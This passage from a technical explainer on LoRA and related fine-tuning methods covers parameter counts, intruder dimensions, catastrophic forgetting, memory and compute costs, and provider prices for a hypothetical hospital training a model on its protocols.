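| All 32 layers | | 6,979,321,856 | 41,943,040 |

The model also has two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, so the two tables add about 1.05 billion weights and bring the total to 8.03 billion. The adapter's 42 million weights are 0.52% of that total.

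The number of adapter weights is proportional to the rank, so there are 2.6 million at rank 1 and 671 million at rank 256. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, gives slightly higher figures for the same model (3 million and 700 million), apparently because it also counts an adapter on the output table.

These percentages refer to the numbers that training adjusts, not to the weights that end up different. The product *BA* is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose entries are generally all nonzero, so adding it to *W* changes practically all 16.8 million effective weights, though not independently of one another.

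### Other ways to add a few weights

Before LoRA, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) introduced a lightweight method in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* that inserts small new layers into BERT, a 2018 Google language model. Each new layer reduces the *d* numbers at a position to *m*, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to *d* numbers and adds it to the original *d* numbers. Researchers call these layers bottleneck adapters because of their narrow middle. Each has 2*md* + *d* + *m* weights. For *d* = 4,096 and *m* = 16, that is 135,184, almost the same as a LoRA adapter on one square matrix. The weights start near zero, so the new layer initially passes its input through almost unchanged.

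Houlsby and colleagues put two bottleneck adapters in every transformer layer. The adapted model trained 3.6% as many weights per task as full fine-tuning and averaged 80.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Adapters slow the model because they run in sequence with its other layers. When Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on single short inputs, bottleneck adapters slowed it by 21–30%. With large batches of longer inputs, the slowdown was 2–3%.

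Two methods from 2021 leave every weight matrix unchanged and train something closer to a prompt. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) placed trained lists of numbers in front of the input at every layer of the model. The model processes them as if they were earlier words, though they match no real words. With 0.1% as many trained parameters, GPT-2 described tables of data in sentences about as well as it did with full fine-tuning. BART summarised news articles slightly worse than it did with full fine-tuning.

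*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) simplified this by adding trained numbers only at the input. For Google's T5 model with 11 billion weights, a trained prompt of five tokens contains 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers. With the paper's default of 100 tokens, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, but only in this largest T5 model. Trained prompts also take up space the model could otherwise use for the user's text.

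These experiments mostly used tasks such as classification and summarising, where the input contains the needed information, so they are weak evidence about whether a few thousand trained parameters could store a hospital's protocols.

In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) kept LoRA's two matrices but compressed the frozen model. They stored each original weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves only 16 possible values. They spaced these values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually follow, and stored a scaling constant for each block of 64 weights. The program expands each compressed matrix back to 16-bit numbers whenever it needs to pass data forwards or the error backwards through it. Training updates only the adapter, which stays in 16-bit form. This let them fine-tune a model of 65 billion weights on a single 48 GB graphics processor.

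Newcomers are most likely to come across LoRA and QLoRA. Thinking Machines calls LoRA the leading lightweight method, and *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) is a recent example of QLoRA's use. Hugging Face's *Quicktour*, the introduction to a widely used library for adapters, still offers trained prompts alongside LoRA, and *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) tries to improve them. Bottleneck adapters are older. *Adapters* (2023), which describes another library, already listed them among the early methods, though the library still supported them.

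### What "leaves the base model unchanged" means

Training an adapter leaves the base model's stored weights, *W*, unchanged. The adapter is a separate, much smaller file. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide, its training software can skip the frozen weights when it saves progress. The guide also describes how to load, switch and delete adapters on a running model. If the hospital dislikes the result, it can delete the adapter and have exactly the model it started with.

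But while the adapter is attached, the model computes *W***x** + (α/*r*)*BA***x** for every input. The second term is zero only for inputs that *BA* maps to zero, and LoRA has no mechanism for applying the adapter to questions about sepsis but not to questions about Milan. Deleting the adapter would undo any damage to the Milan answer, but it would also remove the sepsis protocol.

Houlsby and colleagues wrote that freezing the shared weights gives a model "perfect memory of previous tasks". This was reasonable in their setting, because each task had its own adapter and the user knew which task was coming. A hospital assistant, however, gets questions about old and new facts mixed together, often in the same conversation. It could attach the adapter only for some questions, but it would then need a way to identify them.

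QLoRA trains an adapter on a frozen copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits. Deleting the adapter leaves this rounded copy, so the user can only get the original model back if they kept it.

Users can also merge a LoRA adapter into the model by computing *W* + (α/*r*)*BA* once and storing the result in place of *W*. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. Hu and colleagues presented this as a main advantage over bottleneck adapters, which can't be merged this way because they contain a nonlinear function.

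Merging makes an adapter harder to remove. In principle, anyone who still has *A* and *B* can subtract their product from the merged weights to recover *W*, as Hu and colleagues propose, although rounding may leave small differences. Without the adapter file or a copy of the original weights, the two can't be separated, because the merged weights contain no record of which part came from the adapter. The original weights can be easy to lose by accident, since PyTorch's merging function overwrites the weights that the user gives it unless the user copies them first.

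Merged adapters are also less convenient for serving several groups of users. Thinking Machines points out that a server can hold many separate adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request in the same batch. The cardiology ward and the pharmacy could then use the same base model with different adapters.

### Intruder dimensions

A LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one can score the same on the task they trained on and still differ inside. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for such differences with singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple pieces:

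*W* = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + σ₃**u**₃**v**₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how well the input matches one pattern **v**, multiplies the result by a number σ (the singular value), and produces output in one direction **u**. The patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest, so the first few have the strongest effect on the output. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has up to 4,096 pieces.

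The researchers decomposed each matrix before and after fine-tuning and compared the directions **u**, which they call singular vectors. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A singular vector **y** of the fine-tuned matrix is an *intruder dimension* if

maxᵢ cos(**y**, **u**ᵢ) < ε

where the **u**ᵢ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a threshold such as 0.5. In other words, an intruder is a direction that resembles none of the original ones. They usually searched only the ten strongest directions in each matrix.

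An intruder can resemble none of the original directions, even though together they span the whole space, because it can be an even mixture of very many of them. In two dimensions, any vector has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of the original directions, ignoring sign. In *n* dimensions this minimum falls to 1/√*n*, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

They compared three groups of models:

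- RoBERTa-base, a small model with 125 million weights, which they trained themselves on six classification tasks, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64.
- LLaMA-7B models that other people had trained to follow instructions. Two were fully fine-tuned, one used LoRA and one used QLoRA.
- LLaMA2-7B models trained on mathematics or code by Biderman and colleagues, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks.

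LoRA produced intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, and consistently in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. The fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, at which far more vectors count as intruders. A rank-2,048 LoRA model trained on mathematics also had none and closely resembled full fine-tuning. The clearest exception was training on code, where full fine-tuning and LoRA produced similar numbers of intruders when the researchers searched beyond the ten strongest directions. This may be because code is so unlike the ordinary text on which the model had trained.

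In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) repeated the comparison on newer models and proposed an explanation. The strongest direction an adapter adds to the matrix has strength (α/*r*)σ₁(*BA*), where σ₁(*BA*) is the largest singular value of *BA*. If that strength exceeds a threshold computed from *W* alone, the direction should emerge among the strongest in the combined matrix. LoRA concentrates its change in at most *r* directions, so some can exceed the threshold. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over hundreds of directions, and in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the strongest of these was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to reach the threshold.

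Their formula located the threshold within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices tested. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices did just as well, but that guess requires measuring the trained adapter first and can't be used to identify which matrices are most at risk.

With rank-256 adapters and otherwise identical settings, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with 8–17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and none in OLMo-2-7B. So LoRA doesn't always create intruders, and the choice of base model affects how many appear as much as any training setting does.

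### Shrinking the intruders

A strange direction in a matrix need not do any harm. *VeFA* (2025) objects that merely permuting a matrix can lower cosine similarity, so low similarity doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge. Shuttleworth and colleagues had a more direct test. After training, they found the strongest intruder in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ:

*W*_new = *W* + Δ*W* + (λ − 1)σ**yv**ᵀ

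Δ*W* is the whole change made by fine-tuning, and σ**yv**ᵀ is the intruder's piece of the fine-tuned matrix. Setting λ = 1 leaves the fine-tuned matrix unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the piece. They then measured accuracy on the trained task and forgetting, defined as the rise in the model's loss on text similar to its pretraining data.

| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
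|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, logical entailment | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |

Mild shrinking usually lowered accuracy little or not at all, and it reduced forgetting by a tenth to a third. Severe shrinking also lowered accuracy little at rank 256, but the loss could be large at low ranks, probably because a rank-1 adapter, for example, has only one direction in which to store what it learned.

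Shrinking an original singular vector of similar strength next to the intruder made forgetting worse, so weakening just any strong direction does not reduce forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of LoRA's forgetting.

It is less clear whether the same would hold for newly trained facts. The tasks in these tests were mathematics, code and classification. The loss on general text can also fall without the model recovering a particular fact about Milan. A direction that stores the location of Bergadena might be an intruder too, and shrinking it would then remove the fact.

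### Rank, α and learning rate

For one RoBERTa task, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters at several learning rates. Higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two. In LLaMA2-7B the correlation was weaker, at 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between intruders and accuracy on the trained task, so a user who checks only that accuracy wouldn't notice the added intruders or forgetting.

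LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of the comparisons, even when the two methods did equally well on the task. But at high learning rates, some LoRA models forgot more.

The setting of α also mattered. In most experiments, α was twice the rank. With α fixed at 8 instead, as Hu and colleagues had done for RoBERTa, adapters of every rank had intruders, and the high-rank ones caused much more forgetting than they did when α was twice the rank. Accuracy on the trained tasks was about the same under both settings.

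Higher ranks generally had fewer intruders once the rank passed some threshold, provided that α increased with it. But a higher rank may not always mean less forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting at ranks from 1 to 32 when successive tasks were sufficiently unrelated. This pattern held only approximately on real benchmarks, where forgetting varied by 10–19% between ranks.

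Xie and Alanwar show that lowering the learning rate can both improve a model's mathematics and reduce forgetting. They trained rank-256 adapters on mathematics problems. Mistral-7B then scored 64.6% on a mathematics test, but its score on a common-sense test fell from 62.6% to 53.4%. When they halved the learning rate and trained again, it scored 68.8% on mathematics and 59.0% on common sense, and the share of matrices with intruders fell from 91% to 27%. The same change made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, which had forgotten little at the higher rate.

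### Training adapters in sequence

Hospital protocols change, so the hospital will want to update its model more than once. It could train an adapter on each month's changes, merge it into the model, and train the next month's adapter on the merged model.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this routine by training RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one. After each task they tested the model on all six, retraining the small final layer that produces the answer so that the test measured what the rest of the network had kept. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training went on, LoRA models of every rank got worse at earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and the lowest ranks declined fastest. Each new adapter had added its own intruder dimensions to those already merged, while full fine-tuning had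 largely preserved the original structure.

This reverses the usual finding that LoRA forgets less. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping many separate adapters instead of combining them, which works if each question needs only one. But facts from different months often need to be available together. In that case it is probably safer to train one new adapter from the original weights each time, using all the current material. This takes more computing and requires the hospital to keep its old training data, but the model then has intruder dimensions from only one adapter.

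### Small adapters and large changes

The number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change, and even the overall size of the change to its matrices can be misleading. Xie and Alanwar applied the Mistral adapter at twice its normal strength, but only in the matrices where it exceeded their threshold. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340, so it no longer worked as a language model. A change of the same overall size in the other matrices raised perplexity to 39. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two perplexities differed by a factor of only about one and a half.

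In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only a handful of numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a mixture of fixed random matrices throughout the model. The trained numbers set the mixture, so each one affects many weights at once. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion weights scored 91% on a test of school mathematics problems.

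This result came from reinforcement learning, which may mostly have strengthened abilities the model already had. Training on worked examples instead took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. The thirteen numbers were enough to change how the model answered a whole class of questions, but too few to store a hospital's telephone list.

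## Working out the cost

Suppose the hospital wants to train Llama 3.1 8B, the model with 8.03 billion weights described above, on 500,000 tokens of protocols and contact lists. It uses another model to rewrite every document in ten ways, which produces 5 million tokens of training text, and trains on that text four times. After each pass, it tests the model on 250,000 held-out tokens. In total, the job processes 21 million tokens. Using an adapter instead of full fine-tuning lets the job run on much smaller hardware but lowers the training cost only a little.

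### Memory

Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which work quickly only on numbers held in their own memory. The memory a job needs therefore determines what hardware it can run on.

Running a model takes 2 bytes per weight if the program stores each weight as a 16-bit number. Training takes much more because, as Thinking Machines explains, the program also has to keep a gradient and the optimiser's records for every weight it trains, often at higher precision. With the Adam optimiser and a common mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, there are five numbers for each trained weight:

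| Number | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A high-precision copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 |
| A running average of its recent gradients, in 32 bits | 4 |
| A running average of their squares, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The high-precision copy is needed because training steps are often too small to change a 16-bit value. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for training, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so adding 0.00001 leaves the value unchanged. The program adds up the small steps in the 32-bit copy instead.

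An adapter's frozen weights need none of these extras. The totals for the hospital's model are:

| Method | Frozen weights | Trained weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 8.03 billion × 16 bytes | About 128 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 8.03 billion × 2 bytes | 42 million × 16 bytes | About 17 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16, on a 4-bit base | 8.03 billion × ½ byte | 42 million × 16 bytes | About 5 GB |

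An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning therefore needs at least two H100s, while LoRA at rank 16 can fit on a single 24 GB card. Raising the rank to 256 brings LoRA's total to only about 27 GB, because the frozen weights still take up most of the memory.

These totals depend on how precisely the software stores each number. Keeping every number in 32 bits also takes 16 bytes per trained weight, because the program then doesn't need a separate high-precision copy. Storing Adam's two averages in 8 bits each would reduce full fine-tuning to 10 bytes per weight, or about 80 GB. The 4-bit total rises by about 1.6 GB if the program leaves the two token tables in 16 bits.

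The totals don't include activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to a prediction. The program needs these again when it works backwards through the network. Using an adapter on every matrix saves little of this memory, because the gradient of each *A* depends on the input to its matrix, so the program has to keep those inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, each feed-forward layer produces three lists of 14,336 numbers for every token. Over 32 layers and a batch of 4,096 tokens, those lists alone take about 11 GB. The program can instead keep only the numbers that enter each layer, which take about 1.1 GB, and recompute the rest. It then has to do most of the forward calculation twice.

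### Arithmetic

Thinking Machines worked out how much computation LoRA saves by counting multiply-adds, in which the processor multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. For a weight matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns, full fine-tuning takes three steps per token:

1. Multiply the input by *W* to get the output, which takes *N*² multiply-adds.
2. Multiply the error at the output by *W*ᵀ to get the error at the input, which takes another *N*². Earlier layers need this error to compute their own gradients.
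3. Multiply the error at the output by the input to get the gradient of *W*, which takes another *N*².

The total is 3*N*². LoRA still needs the first two steps for *W*, because its frozen weights help to produce the answer and pass the error back. It skips the third, since *W* doesn't change. Each of its thin matrices has *NR* weights, where *R* is the rank, and goes through all three steps, so the pair adds 6*NR*:

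LoRA / full fine-tuning = (2*N*² + 6*NR*) / 3*N*² = 2/3 + 2*R*/*N*

For *N* = 4,096 and *R* = 16, full fine-tuning takes 50.3 million multiply-adds and LoRA takes 33.9 million, or 67% as many. At rank 256 the ratio is 79%. At about rank 683, a sixth of *N*, both methods take the same number.

The count omits the work attention does to compare positions. Both methods do that work, so LoRA's relative saving is smaller on long documents. The saving is also smaller if the program recomputes activations, because repeating the forward step adds about *N*² to both totals and raises the rank-16 ratio to 76%.

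These counts can be used to make a rough cost estimate. Full fine-tuning takes three multiply-adds, or six operations, per weight per token, so the hospital's job needs about 10¹⁸ operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, around 40% of its theoretical maximum, full fine-tuning takes 42 minutes of processor time and LoRA takes 28. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains open models, charged $8 an hour for an H100 in November 2026. At that rate, full fine-tuning costs about $5.60 and LoRA about $3.80, excluding time spent on setup and failed runs.

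LoRA cuts memory use, excluding activations, by 87%, but arithmetic by only a third. If it needed one and a half times as many passes to learn the same facts, it would save no arithmetic. A hospital with one small GPU may have to use LoRA, while one that rents large GPUs by the hour would save about two dollars by using it.

### Storing and serving the result

At 2 bytes per weight, the rank-16 adapter takes up about 84 MB and a fully fine-tuned model takes up 16 GB. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, describes larger adapter files of a few hundred megabytes, which higher ranks or 32-bit storage would produce. Saving a training run to resume later takes more space, because the program must also save Adam's averages and the high-precision copy. That comes to about 96 GB for full fine-tuning and 0.5 GB for the adapter.

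However, disk space is cheap. *A complete guide to Together AI pricing in 2026* (Nugraha, 2026) lists storage from the cloud company Together AI at $0.16 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) a month, or about $2.40 a month for a full copy of the model. GPU memory costs far more, and a model has to stay loaded there for as long as it is ready to answer questions.

The difference matters most to an organisation that wants many versions of a model. If twenty wards each had a fully fine-tuned model, the weights would take up 320 GB and fill four H100s. Twenty adapters and one shared base model would take up less than 18 GB.

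Because the wards share a base model, the server can also process their questions together. To generate each new token, a GPU reads the model's weights from memory, and it can use one reading to produce the next token for many questions. Twenty fully fine-tuned models have different weights, so each needs its own reading. With adapters, the server multiplies all the inputs by the shared *W* in one batch. It then computes (α/*r*)*BA***x** for each question, using that ward's *A* and *B*, and adds the two results. Reading all twenty adapters adds only about a tenth to the data read. Thinking Machines cites *Punica*, a 2023 paper, for this technique and names vLLM and SGLang as serving programs that include it.

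Keeping an adapter separate slows the model a little. At rank 16, it adds 0.6% to the multiply-adds in the adapted layers. This extra work is split into 448 small matrix multiplications, two for each of the 224 adapted matrices. Each takes some time to start, so the delay is probably more than 0.6%. Fireworks AI's *Cost structure* lists both options, serving up to 100 adapters on one base model or merging a single adapter into the weights "for optimal performance".

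A hospital that needs only one version of the model for everybody gains little from this, because it has to keep one 16 GB model in memory whichever training method it used.

### What providers charge for the same job

Several companies train models for customers and charge by the token. Thinking Machines runs one such service, Tinker, which trains models with LoRA (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Tinker no longer offers Llama 3.1 8B, but Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, at $0.44 per million training tokens in November 2026. Tinker charges the same rate for test passes during training, so the hospital would pay for all 21 million tokens.

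Together AI sells both methods at rates that depend on the size of the model. According to its *Pricing*, it charges for test tokens as well as training tokens. According to Nugraha, the rates in June 2026 for models of up to 16 billion weights were $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA and $0.54 for full fine-tuning.

| Service | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker, Qwen3-8B | $9.24 | Not offered |
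| Together AI, models up to 16 billion weights | $10.08 | $11.34 |
| Estimated processor time at $8 an hour | $3.80 | $5.60 |

Together AI charges about 12% more for full fine-tuning than for LoRA, although the arithmetic suggests a gap of nearly 50%. Many factors affect prices, and a company with thousands of GPUs can spread one model's 128 GB over several of them. Memory may matter more for very large models. Nugraha's table lists only LoRA prices for models with more than 100 billion weights.

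The table's mark-up over GPU time is plausible. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models that customers could train themselves. Huynh works for a competing cloud company, but the rough calculation above gives a similar ratio of 2.4. Customers pay the extra to avoid running the hardware themselves.

The choice of model can affect the price far more than the choice of method. Tinker charges $1.463 per million training tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model with only slightly more weights, so the same job would cost $30.72.

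Billing rules can also change the total. Together AI has a minimum charge of $4 for most models. It normally packs several short examples into one sequence, but if the customer turns packing off, it bills every example as though it had the maximum length. Ten thousand question-and-answer pairs of 30 tokens each contain 300,000 tokens, but with packing off and a maximum of 4,096 tokens, Together AI would bill them as 41 million. If a job stops early, it charges only for the completed steps, so early stopping saves money as well as limiting the damage from unknown facts.

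Hosting usually costs much more than training. Nugraha gives Together AI's price for a dedicated H100 as $6.49 an hour, or $4,673 for 30 days. The hospital's LoRA training costs as much as an hour and a half of hosting. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* warns that these charges continue until the customer stops the model, even when nobody is using it. Fireworks AI shuts down idle deployments after an hour by default, which would suit an assistant that staff use only during the day.

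Some providers avoid the hourly charge by running adapters on base models already running for other customers and billing only for tokens. This may save the hospital thousands of dollars a month with an adapter, but it doesn't work for a fully fine-tuned model, which shares no weights with other customers' models. The hospital should confirm the option with the provider before training, because the companies' own pages are inconsistent. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning* advertises adapters on shared endpoints, while its documentation describes hosting them on a dedicated one. Its *Supported models* adds that customers can fine-tune some models but cannot host the results on its dedicated endpoints. Fireworks AI's price list offers shared hosting for fine-tuned models, but its *Cost structure* page says that LoRA models need a dedicated deployment.

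Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the same price for using a tuned Google model as for its base model in the global region, and 1.5 times that price elsewhere. A hospital that has to keep its data in one country might have to pay the higher rate.

### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, so a hospital starting now cannot use it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, since 2 July the company has also refused training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit training jobs until 6 January 2027.

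Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. That date has already arrived for customers using fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI recommends newer base models as replacements, but customers won't be able to train those on their own facts through the platform after 6 January.

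Other companies still sell fine-tuning, mostly of open models. Customers can use Tinker, Together AI, Fireworks AI or Nebius, which offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also covers both methods, and the guide's Japanese edition lists Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B among the supported models. Fireworks AI's token prices start with larger models, of around 27 billion weights.

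For a hospital, permission to send the data may matter more than price. Stanford RCpedia says that sensitive datasets require local training and that the university has not approved Together AI or Tinker for its data. Fireworks AI offers an agreement under HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. If the hospital has to train on its own machines, the memory figures above matter much more, because it cannot rent a larger GPU for an hour.

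### Costs outside the training run

The hospital has to pay for its training text before it can train anything. To rewrite 500,000 tokens of documents in ten ways, a model reads 5 million tokens and writes another 5 million. At Fireworks AI's November 2026 prices, this costs $3.75 with GPT OSS 120B and $90 with Kimi K3, a more expensive open model, not counting reasoning tokens. Fireworks AI halves its prices for work that can wait. Somebody who knows the protocols then has to check the rewritten text, because a wrong dose would become a training example. The checker's time will probably cost more than the tokens.

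The hospital will also need more than one training run, because it can't know the best settings in advance. Trying three learning rates with full fine-tuning costs about $34 at Together AI's rates. LoRA has more settings to try, including the rank, and testing three learning rates at each of three ranks costs about $91. LoRA can therefore cost more to tune, even though each run is cheaper. Smaller trial runs would reduce both figures.

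Sorting the facts costs about as much as training on them, or more. SliCK, the sorting procedure described earlier, requires 170 answers per fact, so 10,000 facts need 1.7 million answers. With prompts of 100 tokens and answers of 10, this costs around $12 at Tinker's prices for Qwen3-8B if the hospital pays for each prompt once per set of 17 answers, and $43 if it pays for the prompt with every answer. Letting the model reason for 1,000 tokens before each answer would raise the cost to over $1,000, so it makes sense to use reasoning only for retesting the unknown facts. The hospital should also budget for a similar test after training, to find out what the model learned and lost.

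Most of these costs recur when a provider retires the base model, because an adapter works properly only with the weights it was trained on. This can happen quickly. SiliconANGLE reported that Tinker added two Qwen3-VL vision models on 12 December 2025. Thinking Machines retired both six months later, on 12 June 2026, along with Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a model dated April 2025, had about 18 months before retirement.

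The hospital can reuse its training text with a new model, but it has to repeat the search for settings and the tests. It also has to sort the facts again first, because the new model may already be able to reproduce facts that the old one couldn't. Keeping its own copy of an open model's weights would let the hospital decide when to do this work, if it has somewhere to run them.

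## Choosing the size and placement of an adapter

Raising a LoRA adapter's rank from 16 to 256 adds about 10 GB of memory and less than a dollar of processor time to the hospital's training job, so the hospital can choose a rank mainly by how well the adapter learns. In 2024 Biderman and colleagues found LoRA clearly worse than full fine-tuning on large amounts of new material, but in 2025 Thinking Machines found the two equal in most ordinary uses. Differences in data size and learning rate explain much of this apparent conflict. However, both groups mostly tested skills rather than facts, and adapters have stored far fewer facts in practice than their size suggests they could.

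### Code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In separate runs, they trained it on questions with worked answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics), repeated up to 16 times. Their adapters had rank 16, 64 or 256 and covered every matrix in the transformer layers.

They measured learning with HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short working programs, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured forgetting by averaging scores on the multiple-choice tests described earlier. The table compares rank-256 LoRA with full fine-tuning after the same amount of training.

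| Training data | Subject score, LoRA | Subject score, full | General score, LoRA | General score, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Code questions, 4 passes | 0.498 | 0.470 | 0.631 | 0.512 |
| Mathematics pages, 20 billion tokens | 0.202 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Mathematics questions, 4 passes | 0.625 | 0.642 | 0.599 | 0.590 |

When trained on plain documents, LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning. It needed all 20 billion tokens of code to roughly match the 0.218 that full fine-tuning scored with 4 billion. When trained on questions and answers, it matched full fine-tuning, although for code only at rank 256. Full fine-tuning peaked at 0.497 after eight passes through the code questions, while after four passes LoRA had reached 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64.

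LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly less after training on mathematics. With plain code, part of this advantage came from learning less. When full fine-tuning had reached 0.218 on HumanEval, its general score was 0.599, only 0.018 below that of the LoRA model with about the same programming score. With code questions, LoRA forgot less without learning less. It matched the best programming score of full fine-tuning and had a general score of 0.631, compared with 0.446 for full fine-tuning.

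To measure how full fine-tuning had changed the weights, Biderman and colleagues also subtracted each original matrix from its fine-tuned version and counted how many directions they needed to account for 90% of the difference. Even after 250 million tokens of code, the count was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with further training. This may be why LoRA fell behind, but it doesn't prove that the task needs so many directions. They point out that a low-rank solution may exist that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find.

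### When LoRA keeps up

For *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset. They tried ranks from 1 to 512, searched for the best learning rate in each case, and measured loss rather than the number of problems solved.

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning produced nearly the same learning curve, in which loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower ranks followed this curve at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks soonest. They kept improving after that, but more slowly than full fine-tuning. On small and medium datasets, an adapter of sufficient rank finished training before it fell behind.

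On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples the program processes before each update) grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so the hospital can avoid most of this gap by using them.

In a later, larger comparison, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four companies' real tasks, with 5,000 examples each. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons. But LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

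They also varied the rank in two Qwen3 models. Compared with rank 64, rank 8 raised the loss by 0.006–0.010 and rank 32 by less than 0.003. Rank 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 in three cases and raised it slightly in the fourth. A loss increase of 0.01 means the model gives the right token about 1% less probability on average, so even rank 8 was only slightly worse on these tasks.

### Learning rate

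LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two methods on 14 models and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher, or perhaps fifteen times in very short runs. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with LoRA doing best at 0.001 for every model size they tested. They lowered the rate gradually during each run, whereas Thinking Machines held it constant. When O'Neill's group tried a constant rate on one model, 0.001 was too high, so the schedule probably explains much of the difference.

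A poorly chosen learning rate can distort a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares them on classifying unsafe prompts, using learning rates chosen in advance. Both rates turned out to be four times too high, which lowered LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. That 3.2-point difference is larger than full fine-tuning's lead at those rates, which was about two points.

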